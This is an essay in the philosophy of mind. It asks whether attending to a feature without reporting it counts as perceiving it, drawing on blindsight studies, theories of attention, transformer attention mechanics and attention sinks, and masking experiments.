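# Whether attending to a feature without reporting it amounts to perceiving it

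## The question and the argument behind it

People, animals and machines can respond to things they do not report. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether patients who do this also perceive those things. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, whose internal activity researchers can inspect in detail.

The human case is blindsight, a term coined by Weiskrantz and colleagues. Damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* recounts that Pöppel, Held and Frost asked patients with such damage to guess where in the blind area a stimulus had appeared and to point to it. The patients pointed to the right place but maintained that they could see nothing there. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization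 in Homonymous Hemianopia* describes patients who moved their eyes to a light on command, said they were not aware of it, and attributed their success to chance.

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues gave edited pictures to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. One small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, answered "four" 99.43% of the time when given pictures of mammals with a fifth leg. Yet a simple classifier could tell five-legged animals from four-legged ones with 95.26% accuracy, using the activity of the part of the model that processes images. In another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers measured how much weight the last layer gave to each region of the picture as the model produced its answer. When a car's Audi badge had five rings instead of four, all five got a high weight, but the model answered "4". Vo and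 colleagues conclude that such models can *see* (their italics) the correct information, and that memorised knowledge then sways the answer.

The cases are less alike than they seem. The patient guesses correctly but does not acknowledge seeing anything. The model answers incorrectly, and it was asked about the picture, not about what it had registered. The patient's behaviour is enough to show sensitivity to the light, whereas nearly all the evidence that the model is sensitive to the fifth leg comes from inside the model.

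Getting from the inside of a model to the word "see" takes an argument. For any system and any feature F, it runs:

1. A study of the system's internals shows that it attended to feature F.
2. So the system attended to F.
3. Whatever attends to F perceives F.
4. Not reporting F does not count against perceiving it.
5. So the system perceived F.

Attention, in psychology, is the selection of some things over others for further processing or action. Perceiving is registering something in one's surroundings or input in the way seeing and hearing do, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. A report is an answer, in words or by a button press, that a system gives because of the state the answer describes.

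The conclusion follows from (2) and (3) alone. Claim (4) is there to block the obvious objection that a system which had perceived F would have said so.

### How a transformer turns input into output

Transformers are the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current AI assistants. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Interpretability researchers commonly describe the next steps using terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vector at each position is the start of a residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The layers run in a fixed order, and GPT-3, an older model, has 96 of them.

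A layer has two parts, attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads copy information into the stream at one position from the streams at other positions, in most language models only earlier ones. The attention weights set how much they copy from each position. The MLP then works on each position separately. If h is the vector that reaches a layer, the heads turn it into h′ = h + Attn(h), where Attn also draws on the vectors at the other positions. The MLP turns h′ into h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), which goes on to the next layer.

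Gurnee and colleagues (2026) write in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the stream holds little more than the identity of one token at the start. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the stream's vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and the system picks a next token, adds it to the input and runs again. When a model answers "four", the word is a token picked in this way.

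Each layer adds to the stream, so what it writes there stays unless a later layer removes it. The number of legs could therefore remain in the stream from an early layer to the last without any later layer using it.

In a vision-language model such as LLaVA-OneVision-S, a separate network, the vision encoder, divides the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A projection converts these vectors to the size the language model uses (here from 1,152 numbers to 896), and they are placed in the same sequence as the text tokens. The same layers then process both. Information about a fifth leg can therefore be lost in the encoder, the projection or the language model, and an observer cannot tell which from the wrong answer alone.

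Finding out means studying the activity of a trained model that wasn't built to explain itself, which is why this kind of work is called post-hoc interpretability. Here, a feature is a property of the input, such as the number of legs on an animal or the language of a passage, and its representation is the activity inside the system that stands for it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "feature" for both. The complaint is fair, since Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a structure in the model's activity in their large recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

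A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a feature from internal activity. The classifier that distinguished five legs from four was a probe. An intervention changes the internal activity to see how the output changes. Researchers may delete part of the activity (ablation), replace it with activity from another run (patching) or push it in a chosen direction (steering).

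### What could defeat each step

Whether a study of a model's internals shows attention to F is an empirical question, and flawed methods can undermine the evidence. A probe can succeed because the information is present, even if the rest of the model does not use it. Barez and colleagues warn that probes do not in general provide causal evidence about the role of what they find. Interventions provide better evidence, because a change in the output shows that the altered activity mattered. But a system might use a feature without having selected it over anything else, and then it is not obvious that the system attended to it. An intervention that leaves the output unchanged does not prove that the feature was unused, because a model may represent the same thing in several places and the researchers may have altered only one.

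The step from (1) to (2), from a study showing that something happened to its having happened, can fail if "attention" changes meaning between them. A researcher who finds high attention weights on the five rings has found attention in the engineer's sense. But (2) has to be about attention in the psychologist's sense for (3), a claim about attention and perception, to apply to it. Whether the engineer's attention is a case of the psychologist's is in dispute.

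Claim (3) is universal, so one clear counterexample would refute it. Someone doing a sum in their head, for example, attends to the numbers without perceiving them. The natural repair is to restrict the claim to features of what is currently in front of the system. A counterexample would then have to involve attending to a feature of a present stimulus without perceiving it. The restricted claim would also fail if perception required something that attention does not supply, such as conscious experience.

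Claim (4) is about evidence, and cases in which a missing report is informative count against it. Suppose a person with good eyesight looks around a well-lit room, wants to be helpful, and says that there is no piano in it. That is good evidence that they did not perceive a piano, so (4) cannot hold of every system in every situation. At best, it holds where something is known to interfere with reporting what is perceived, and a defender has to say what that is in each case. Where (4) fails, the missing report is evidence against (5). Since (2) and (3) together entail (5), it is also evidence that (2) or (3) is false.

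The only weakness in (5) itself is the ambiguity of "perceived", which may or may not imply an experience. An argument that establishes one reading does not establish the other.

### Not reporting, and not being able to yet

A person reading a novel could say at any moment what language it is in, but normally does not. The language is still reportable in the sense used by Gurnee and colleagues, because the person can put it into words on request, as a model might with a feature of its own input. Being unable to report is different, because no question brings out the right answer. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, cite an example from arithmetic, in which a language model adds two numbers but its account of how it did so has little to do with how it reached the result. Not reporting a feature hardly counts against perceiving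 it when one could report it if asked, but being unable to report it might, depending on the cause.

There is also being unable to report *yet*, and "yet" can mean at least three things.

On one reading, a feature that cannot yet be reported becomes reportable at a later stage of the same computation, after a short delay and without outside help. In people, according to Dehaene and Naccache, a stimulus that crosses the threshold of awareness sets off a widespread burst of brain activity about 250 milliseconds after it appears, and on their theory the person can report it only then. Something similar may hold across the layers of a language model. Gurnee and colleagues devised a tool, the Jacobian lens, that lists the words a model's activity at a given layer disposes it to say, averaged over many contexts. In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and coherent content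 appears only later. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is imperfect, so noise in the early layers does not prove that nothing there is reportable.

Language models track how many characters a line contains, which helps them predict where the line will break. Dehaene and Naccache note that this count is normally absent from the representations that the lens picks out, but appears there when a task requires the model to use it. Because asking about the count changes the computation, it is not obvious whether the answer reflects a state the model was already in or one that the question produced.

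"Without reporting it" can also mean that a system doesn't report the feature until it has had further training. Vo and colleagues found that models explicitly trained in counting averaged 36.02% on their altered images, against 17.05% for five leading general-purpose models. The comparison was between different models, not the same models before and after training, so it only suggests what training might do. The nearest parallel in people is perceptual learning in a blind field, and *Evidence for perceptual learning with repeated stimulation* makes a case for it. A report after training is weak evidence about what the system perceived earlier, because training may have created the ability to register the feature as well as the ability to name it.

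### Perceiving and consciously experiencing

The argument does not require a perceiver to have experiences. If blindsight is what it appears to be, patients register and locate stimuli without experiencing them, and many researchers are willing to call that unconscious perception. Whether a model perceives the fifth leg is likewise a separate question from whether it consciously experiences the leg.

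The second of those questions divides again, because "consciousness" can mean access consciousness or phenomenal consciousness. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that the philosopher Ned Block used the term access consciousness for information that is available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible control. Phenomenal consciousness is having an experience, such as the way red looks to someone. Gurnee and colleagues study access and take no position on how it relates to experience. Dehaene and Naccache, by contrast, hold that to be conscious of something is for it to enter a "global workspace", a shared store from which many processes in the brain can read, and they see no further ingredient that a machine could not in principle have.

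If we replace "perceives" with "is access conscious of" throughout the argument, (4) becomes partly false by definition. A system can be access conscious of F without being asked about it, since availability is enough. But if it could not report F however it was asked, it lacks part of what makes up access consciousness, so its failure to report does count against its being access conscious of F.

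If consciousness means phenomenal consciousness, the claim open to challenge is (3), which now says that whatever attends to a feature experiences it. Blindsight would refute this if patients attend to stimuli that they do not experience at all, but whether they experience nothing is contested. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual blindsight results in a patient, GR, and then found evidence in a third experiment that GR had conscious but severely degraded vision. All eight patients in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* reported some conscious vision or non-visual sensation in the blind field at least occasionally, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials. One said, "I could sense there was movement." If such faint experiences guide the patients' pointing, blindsight is poor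 conscious vision that patients report incompletely, and it does not support the idea of perceiving without experience.

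## What attention is, in people and in transformers

Psychologists had studied attention for more than a century before engineers gave its name to an operation in neural networks. The step from (1) to (2) depends on how much human attention and this operation have in common, which is hard to judge because there is no agreed theory of human attention.

William James wrote in 1890 that attention implies "withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". In 1958 the psychologist Donald Broadbent attributed this to the brain's limited capacity. In his theory, a first stage processes everything that reaches the senses, and a second can process only a little of it. His followers counted a stimulus as attended if it got through the bottleneck between the two stages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, many psychologists still take limited capacity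 for granted, but few now believe in a single bottleneck. People process much that they do not attend to, and the meaning of a stimulus they ignored can affect their later responses. Showing that a system processed a feature therefore does not show that the system attended to that feature.

### Four philosophical accounts

In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, the philosopher Wayne Wu starts from how experimenters get people to attend: they set a task that people can do only by selecting the right target. In dichotic listening, for instance, people hear two streams of speech at once and repeat one aloud. Anyone who repeats the correct stream must have selected it, and researchers conclude that they attended to it. Wu generalises this into a sufficient condition for attention: "If S selects X to guide response, then S attends to X".

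The condition can be met without report. People move their eyes one to three times a second, or between 61,000 and 184,000 times a day by Wu's calculation, and they notice few of these movements. Researchers credit bees with spatial attention because bees can respond selectively to a location. A system that cannot report could therefore attend, if what it selects guides something it does. The condition doesn't settle whether a system attends to a feature that it registers but that guides no response.

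Critics have proposed possible cases of selection without attention. Sebastian Watzl describes coming home and switching on the light without focusing on the switch. Cat Saint-Croix points out that people climbing stairs use the distance between steps with a precision they are almost never conscious of. Wu answers that both are cases of automatic attention, which people often fail to notice. That is a fair reply to anyone who relies on introspection, but it makes the condition hard to test, because a defender can call any unnoticed selection automatic attention.

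Denis Buehler's objection is better because it rests on an experiment. In the attentional blink, people watch a rapid series of stimuli for two targets, and spotting the first often makes them miss the second. Joo and colleagues (2009) used two groups of circles as the second target and asked which group had the larger average size. People answered accurately, with no blink. Buehler infers that they selected the average size for their answer without attending to it. Wu replies that the experiment ruled out only *focused* attention, directed at single objects, and that Joo and colleagues themselves said people judge averages best with attention spread over the whole display. Wu's reading of this experiment seems more convincing to me, though it leaves open whether every selection that guides a response is attention of some kind.

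Christopher Mole denies that any particular process is attention. He compares attention to unison in an orchestra, which no single player produces. A person attends to a task when the processes relevant to it work together to serve it and nothing irrelevant is going on, so Mole accepts that full attention is rare. On this view, a person who cannot report can still attend, unless reporting is the task. But measuring one component could not establish that a person is attending, since the same activity might serve the task on one occasion and be irrelevant to it on another.

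For Watzl, attention is the process that gives a mind its priority structure, which ranks the things in it by precedence. He holds that every conscious creature has such a structure, but this does not imply that everything with one is conscious. A system might rank what it registers without being able to describe the ranking. But to show that a system attends to a feature, a researcher would have to show where the feature ranks among everything else the system is handling.

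Jesse Prinz's account is the only one on which failing to report a feature is strong evidence against having attended to it. He identifies attention with the process that makes perceptual representations available to working memory, the short-term store from which people reason and answer questions. He thinks this process also makes those representations conscious. People can normally report what is in working memory, so if a cooperative person cannot report a feature when asked, that is evidence that they did not attend to it. On this account claim (3) is easy to defend, since whatever attends to a feature of a stimulus perceives it consciously, but (2) is much harder to establish. Prinz writes that those who disagree with his analysis "could simply drop the term 'attention'".

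### Attending to a place, an object or a feature

The argument concerns attention to a feature, but many experiments measure attention to a place. Psychologists often compare attention to a spotlight that moves around the visual field, and location does seem to have a special role. To attend to the triangles on a screen, a person first has to find them. But objects matter too. John Duncan showed in 1984 that attention shifts more readily between two places on one object than between two places equally far apart on different objects.

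People can attend to one feature of a sound even when its location doesn't set it apart. Hermann von Helmholtz told his readers to play a G on the piano and then, while imagining that G, to play a low C. They would then hear the G as an overtone within the C, though the overtone and the whole note reach the listener from the same place.

Attending *to* a feature also differs from attending *by* one. Chapman and Denison (2025), in *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, mention a person waiting for a ride-share car who learns its colour and can immediately prioritise cars of that colour. The person uses colour to select cars, but may want to know each car's number plate.

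Vo and colleagues found high weights on all five rings of the altered Audi badge, which is a finding about a region of the picture. Even if those weights amounted to attention in the psychologist's sense, it could have been attention to the place, the badge or the rings, and not to the number of rings, which was the feature in question. A person can likewise attend to a flock of birds without attending to how many there are.

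### What an attention head computes

In a transformer, each attention head calculates

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Q, K and V are tables of numbers with one row for each position in the input. The head produces them by multiplying the residual-stream vector at each position by three matrices learned in training. A row of Q is a *query*, a row of K is a *key*, and a row of V is a *value*. The match between queries and keys determines which positions the head copies from, and it copies the values at those positions.

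The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, which the head computes by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. For vectors of given lengths, the score is higher the more closely they align.

The d under the square root is the number of entries in each query and key. Longer vectors tend to have larger dot products. If the entries are independent and each has a variance of 1, a typical dot product is about √d in size, and dividing by √d brings it to about 1. Without the division, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, large scores would push the softmax into a range where its gradients are small, so the model would learn very slowly.

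The softmax turns the scores s for one position into attention weights α:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

The weights αᵢⱼ are all positive, and they add up to 1 over the positions j the head can read. Multiplying them by V gives the head's output at position i, which is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. Another matrix then converts this output to the size of the residual stream.

So a head selects positions, though it may select them because of a feature. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) cites research that found that some heads consistently pick out neighbouring positions, while others follow grammatical relations over long distances, such as the one between a subject and its verb. The keys and values come from different matrices, so the feature that gets a position selected may differ from the information the head copies. For example, a head could select patches of a picture because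 they show legs, but copy only their colour.

### A large weight can carry very little

Suppose a head gives three positions scores of 2, 1 and 0, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1.

| Position | Score | Weight | Length of value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

Position A gets two thirds of the weight but contributes least to the head's output, nearly all of which comes from B. A researcher who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that the head was mainly using A.

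This point comes from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020), which studied BERT, an early transformer from Google, as it processed 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put unusually large weights on punctuation and on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the transformed vector it applied to, and found that these tokens contributed little. For the separator, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter where the weight was larger. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

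Later models show the same pattern on a larger scale. An *attention sink* is a position that draws a large share of the weight despite having little meaning, and it is usually the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to that token.

The softmax helps to explain why, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. A head's weights can reflect that one position matches better than another, but they cannot all be zero when nothing matches well. The head can still produce an output close to zero by putting its weight on a position with a tiny value. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that when all the weight falls on one position, the output is zero only if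 that position's value is zero.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in another model, Gemma 7B, that works in this way. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. The value vector is longest at the apostrophe and shortest at the first token, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream in the first case and hardly anything in the second. They argue that adding so little is useful because it keeps information from different positions from blending too much over many layers. The effect of changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt spread much further through the model when they removed the first token.

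If sinks exist because a head cannot abstain, giving it a way to abstain should move them. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tests this on small models with 124 million parameters. The standard model put 6.0% of its weight on the first position and shrank the value vector there to 0.42 times the length of later ones. Models with an added "phantom" position, which corresponds to no real token, put the weight on that position instead, and the value vector at the first position kept an ordinary length.

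Sinks do matter in some cases. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports measurements of the sinks that form on parts of a picture in vision-language models. In models whose layers can all read the whole input, the sinks received between 29% and 77% of the attention within the picture, but their contributions were only 3% to 16% as long as the head's output. In Gemma-4, some layers read only a limited stretch of the input and cannot reach the sink in the text. In those layers, the picture sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and their contributions were 1.00 to 1.20 times as long as the whole output. (The ratio can exceed 1 because contributions that point in different directions partly cancel.) Removing these sinks changed the direction of the output, while removing the sinks in the other models hardly changed it. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis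 according to which the sink encodes global information that affects the model's output.

The same pattern of attention weights can have almost no effect on the output in one model and dominate it in another, so the weights on the Audi badge do not show how much information the layer copied from it.

### Whether transformers attend

Measuring contributions instead of weights shows more accurately what a head copies, but the copying might still not be attention. Whether it is attention depends on which features of human attention are essential. The four accounts and the older theories suggest several, including competition, limited capacity, a task, and a subject who has the task.

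Heads do involve a kind of competition. If the score of position C in the table rises from 0 to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. B loses a third of its weight although nothing about B has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes races, in which competitors run independently and the best result wins, from struggles, in which they suppress one another. A head calculates its scores separately, as in a race, but the softmax then divides the weight among the positions instead of giving it all to the highest score. Bensemann, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Relating Blindsight and AI*, call this soft attention, as opposed to hard attention, which uses only a small area of the input. Human attention can be divided too, so dividing the weight in this way still counts as selection.

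The case for limited capacity is weaker. A head's weights have a fixed total, which limits the proportions in which it mixes the values but does not reduce the amount of processing. The head still scores every position it can read, and the MLP processes every position whatever weights the heads gave it. The size of the values does impose a real limit. Each of the twelve heads in a BERT layer works with vectors a twelfth the size of the stream, so no single head can copy everything at a position, though other heads may copy the rest. This is not much of a bottleneck for a theory like Broadbent's, but the theories of Wu, Mole and Watzl do not require one.

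Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, reject the name "attention" for what transformers do when they process pictures. They argue that the operation groups similar parts of a picture, as the human visual system does when picking out objects, and that this is a different function from attention. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that early layers in many such models do favour similar parts, but note that drawing on dissimilar parts can supply context. Grouping therefore describes some of what heads do, and it doesn't rule out attention on Wu's account, because a system could group an object's parts as part of selecting that object for a response.

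Another difficulty is that Wu's condition applies to a *subject* who selects something to guide a response. An attention head is no more a subject than a single neuron in a bee is. If anything in a transformer attends, it is the whole model, and the selection has to make a difference to what the model does. Many large weights fail that test, including most of those on sinks, but others may pass it. If a model gives a different answer because it selected the rings, and would have selected something else had the question been about the wheels, then it has done something close to what experimenters ask of bees and people. Wu does not say whether a language model could be a subject, and anyone who thinks it could not will deny that it attends, no matter how it selects.

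Task-dependence is easier to find. Training fixes a head's matrices, but the queries depend on the input, so the same head can attend to different positions when the question changes. That would not be enough for Mole, who would ask whether the rest of the processing served the task as well. Heads that put their weight on an attention sink might count in the model's favour here, because a head that has nothing to add to the current task and writes almost nothing does not disturb the unison.

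Watzl's account is difficult to apply because a transformer has no single set of weights to serve as a priority structure. Each head in each layer produces its own ordering of the positions. A researcher could combine these orderings, perhaps by how much each position affects the final output, but would have to show that the combined ordering played a role in the model and was not just a convenient summary. Prinz's account applies only if something in the model does the job of working memory. The representations that Gurnee and colleagues found to be available for report are a candidate. A head can copy a feature from one position to another without making it available for report, so copying alone would not be attention on this view.

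Philosophers and others writing recently about transformers have mostly addressed other questions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a head as determining "what information to seek" and where to find it, as part of an argument about understanding. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod uses the architecture to derive a theory of how context affects the meaning of words. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues come closer to the question in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (2026). They take from Mole and Watzl the idea that attention is "a dynamic prioritization regime rather than a static filter", and propose testing whether AI systems have a model of their own attention. Their proposal needs an argument that what transformers do is attention in Mole's or Watzl's sense, and they give little argument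 for that claim.

### Attention without an attention mechanism

A transformer may have the mechanism called attention without clearly attending. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested whether a system can also attend without that mechanism. They used convolutional networks, an older type of network that passes small filters over a picture, to study covert attention, in which people attend to part of a scene without moving their eyes.

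In *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein trained networks to detect whether a picture contained a target. They built in no attention mechanism, no limited resource and no feedback from later layers to earlier ones. The network had 200,000 artificial neurons, according to Fernandez (2024) in *AI learns to pay covert attention*. In one task the target was a faint tilted line on the left or the right, and a box cued one side. When the target appeared, it was inside the box 80% of the time.

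The networks detected the target better when it appeared where the cue indicated, as people do. They also reproduced two other standard effects. More distracting objects made the search harder, and a familiar arrangement of distractors made the target easier to find. Making the networks smaller did not change the cueing and context effects, although one would expect smaller networks to show them more strongly if they came from a shortage of resources. The networks did about as well as an ideal observer, a mathematical model that uses the information in the picture as well as possible. Unlike that model, they could also handle cues that were not in their training.

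A later study, described in UC Santa Barbara's *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* (2025), examined all 180,000 units in each of ten trained networks. Some units responded more to the target when the box surrounded it. Others were excited by a cue and target on one side and inhibited by them on the other, a pattern that attention researchers had not reported in animals. Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein then found cells of this second kind in existing brain recordings from mice doing a cueing task (*Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*).

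Chapman and Denison explain the behaviour more simply. The target usually came with a box, so the networks learned to detect the combination. When the target appeared without the box, the units that detected the combination didn't help, and accuracy fell. There is evidence that simple learning of this sort can make a network selective. In *The Emergence of Selective Attention through Probabilistic Associations between Stimuli and Actions*, Simione and Nolfi (2016) trained a network on a task in which the context determined which of two stimuli mattered. The network learned to filter out the other one, again without any special architecture.

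Chapman and Denison doubt that learned associations can explain all of human attention. People can follow a new instruction without training, and can attend to a place without knowing what will appear there. They also cite experiments in which a second cue tells people exactly which location to answer about. The first cue then no longer helps people work out where the target is, but they still do better at the location they had already attended to. Using the first cue would not improve a trained network's performance on this task. Attention in people seems to change how well they register a stimulus, whereas in the networks the cue mostly improved the decision about whether a target was there.

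The objection about flexibility may weaken as networks improve. *A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing* (Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein, 2026) reports that a network with no built-in attention mechanism can also use words as cues, much as people do. The objection about registering the stimulus matters more for claim (3), because a cue that only changes a system's decision about what is there gives no reason to think that the system perceives it any better.

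The Santa Barbara networks show that a system does not need the operation called attention to produce the behaviour by which psychologists recognise covert attention. A researcher therefore cannot conclude that a system did not attend to a feature because it put no attention weights on that feature, or because it has no attention weights at all. The result also raises a problem for Wu's treatment of bees. If responding selectively to a cued location is enough for a bee to count as attending, it is hard to see why it is not enough for the networks, unless a bee is a subject and a network is not. Anyone who objects that the networks merely learned associations has to consider whether the bees did anything more.

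## People who attend to what they say they do not see

Mole's *Attention and Consciousness* describes it as common sense that people are conscious of everything they pay attention to. If this is true, claim (3) holds for people even on its most demanding reading, on which perceiving a feature means experiencing it. Psychologists have looked for counterexamples since the 1990s, and their first candidate was a patient with blindsight.

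### Attention in a blind field

The patient, known as GY, has damage to the primary visual cortex on one side and reports no visual experience in the right half of his visual field. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004) gave him a cueing task much like the one used with the Santa Barbara networks, but measured how quickly he responded. People usually respond faster to a target at the cued place, and psychologists take this as a sign that they were attending to it.

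GY judged the orientation of a stimulus in his blind field faster when a cue had indicated its location. He was no less accurate, so he wasn't gaining speed by taking less care. He was still not aware of the stimuli. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, even cues inside the blind field could direct his attention, including to a place some distance from the cue. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* reports a similar benefit when monkeys with damage to the same part of the brain had to find targets with their eyes.

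GY is a counterexample to (3) if perceiving requires experience and he has none, although some researchers suspect that blindsight is weak conscious vision. He is not a counterexample if unconscious perception is possible, because he can tell how the stimulus is oriented. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, say that blindsight patients have *objective* awareness of such stimuli, because their judgments about them are more accurate than chance, but lack the *subjective* awareness that would lead them to say they saw something.

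*Neural Correlates of Visuospatial Attention to Unseen Stimuli in Hemianopic Patients* (Sanchez-Lopez, Savazzi and colleagues, 2019) reports on five patients who showed neither kind. Brain damage had left them blind in half or a quarter of the visual field. They faced two flickering striped discs, one in the blind area and one in the matching sighted area. The left disc flickered at 11 Hz and the right at 13 Hz. The brain's electrical activity follows the flicker, so scalp electrodes can measure the response to each disc separately. In each of 40 blocks of about 18 seconds, the patients attended to one side and pressed a key when the stripes there briefly tilted.

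They detected 45.8% of the tilts on the sighted side but never responded to one on the blind side, and when asked after every block, they said they had seen nothing there. Yet at three electrodes over the back of the head, the brain's response to the unseen disc was stronger when they attended to the blind side than to the sighted side. In 18 healthy participants, attention had an effect over most of the scalp.

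The sample was small, with five patients who had different injuries, but the result poses a difficulty for (3). If the patients attended to the disc, (3) implies that they perceived something they could neither describe nor respond to. But they may have attended only to that side of space.

### Hiding things from people with normal sight

Researchers can also hide a stimulus from people with normal sight. In *Attended but unseen*, Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood hid stimuli from four observers by using a mask, a second stimulus that follows the first so closely that people see only the second. An arrow pointed up or down, and then two small discs, one red and one green, appeared above and below the centre of the screen. Moments later a ring surrounded the place where each disc had been. Both rings were the same colour, and the observers pressed a button to report that colour.

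People respond faster when a hidden disc matches the ring's colour and slower when it doesn't. One disc matched and the other did not, and the two rings were identical, so the arrow could affect speed only by changing how much each disc influenced the response. The arrow had this effect on all four observers. Afterwards none of them mentioned any discs, and they denied seeing any even when the experimenters asked directly. A slowed-down replay astonished them. When they then tried to pick which of two sequences contained discs, none did better than chance over 1,400 attempts each.

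These observers could do less than GY, who could judge the stimulus when asked. But their visual systems must have registered the colours of the discs, or the discs could not have affected their responses.

In 2006, Jiang and colleagues showed an erotic picture to one eye and rapidly changing, high-contrast noise to the other, so that people saw only the noise. Live Science reported that 40 heterosexual and homosexual men and women then judged which way a small pattern was tilted. They were more accurate when the pattern appeared where an erotic picture had been. Some pictures repelled attention instead, depending on the sex of the nude model and the sexual orientation of the viewer.

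The visual system had to register a good deal about the pictures for that to happen. But a person does not necessarily attend to a picture that draws their attention to a place. The effect itself is also in some doubt. Novák, Bártová and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Bias and Recognition of Sexual Images*, found no reliable pull of attention towards erotic pictures in 113 people. They conclude that the pull is small or absent, or that the usual test measures it poorly. Their pictures were in plain view, however, so the study was not a repeat of the 2006 experiment.

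Baier, Goller and Ansorge (2020), in *Awareness and Stimulus-Driven Spatial Attention as Independent Processes*, varied how visible a stimulus was separately from whether it attracted attention. In their first experiment, 25 students saw 24 discs for 51 milliseconds, each with a slice missing. Masking rings appeared at the same time as the discs or up to 289 milliseconds later. A line then pointed to the position of one disc, and the students chose between two possible positions for its missing slice. On some trials, one disc differed in colour from the others, which attracts attention automatically.

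The students were right 70.9% of the time when the disc in question had the odd colour, 61.1% when another disc did, and 63.9% when none did. The timing of the masks also affected accuracy, but the benefit of the odd colour did not depend on it. A statistical comparison favoured two separate effects over an interaction by 135 to 1. In a later experiment, students rated the visibility of the disc from 1 to 4. The eight with the lowest ratings in the analysis gave an average of 2.23 when the disc in question had the odd colour and 2.15 when another disc did.

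The word "independent" in the title is too strong for this result. Attention helped about as much when the disc was hard to see as when it was easy, but it also made the disc seem slightly more visible. Baier and colleagues think that the students probably saw the odd colour and that the masks hid only the missing slice, so the students were not attending to something wholly invisible.

The experiment is better evidence about features. A student could attend to a red disc among green ones, be conscious of its colour, and have no idea where the slice was missing. So a person can attend to a thing without perceiving every feature of it.

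### A place or the thing in it

Mole (2007) had already argued that effects like the one with the hidden pictures do not require attention to anything outside conscious experience. Mole replied to the experiments on GY that a person can attend to a place without attending to what is in it. For example, each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. With one eye closed, a person can attend to the part of the scene that falls on the open eye's blind spot, but does not thereby attend to a mark wholly inside it. Perhaps GY likewise attends to part of his blind field, and this speeds up his processing of whatever is there.

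In *Response to Mole*, Koch and Tsuchiya insisted that people can attend to completely invisible objects. They complained that Mole had not said exactly what counts as attending to the thing itself. Mole reports that they doubted the distinction between a place and its contents was more than logical.

Psychologists can measure it, though, because attention shifts more readily within an object than between objects, as Duncan had found. Egly, Driver and Rafal tested this in 1994 by cueing one end of one of two rectangles. People responded faster to a target at the other end of the same rectangle than to one equally far from the cue in the other rectangle.

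In 2013 Norman, Heywood and Kentridge repeated the experiment with rectangles that people could not see (*Object-Based Attention Without Awareness*). Ten participants looked at a 22-by-22 grid of small striped patches. Inside two rectangles the stripes ran at right angles to those outside, and every 30 milliseconds all the stripes switched between vertical and horizontal. The contrast at the rectangles' edges was always there, but the stripes switched too fast for anyone to see it. Participants described flickering lines or crosses.

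A white disc then flashed at one end of one rectangle as a cue, and a red or green disc followed. The participants pressed a button to say which colour it was.

| Position of the coloured disc | Average response time |
|---|---|
| Same place as the cue | 456.7 ms |
| Other end of the same rectangle | 482.9 ms |
| Equally far away, in the other rectangle | 488.8 ms |

The last two rows differ by only 5.9 milliseconds, but a difference of that size is not unusual in such experiments, even when people can see the objects. The difference is also unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

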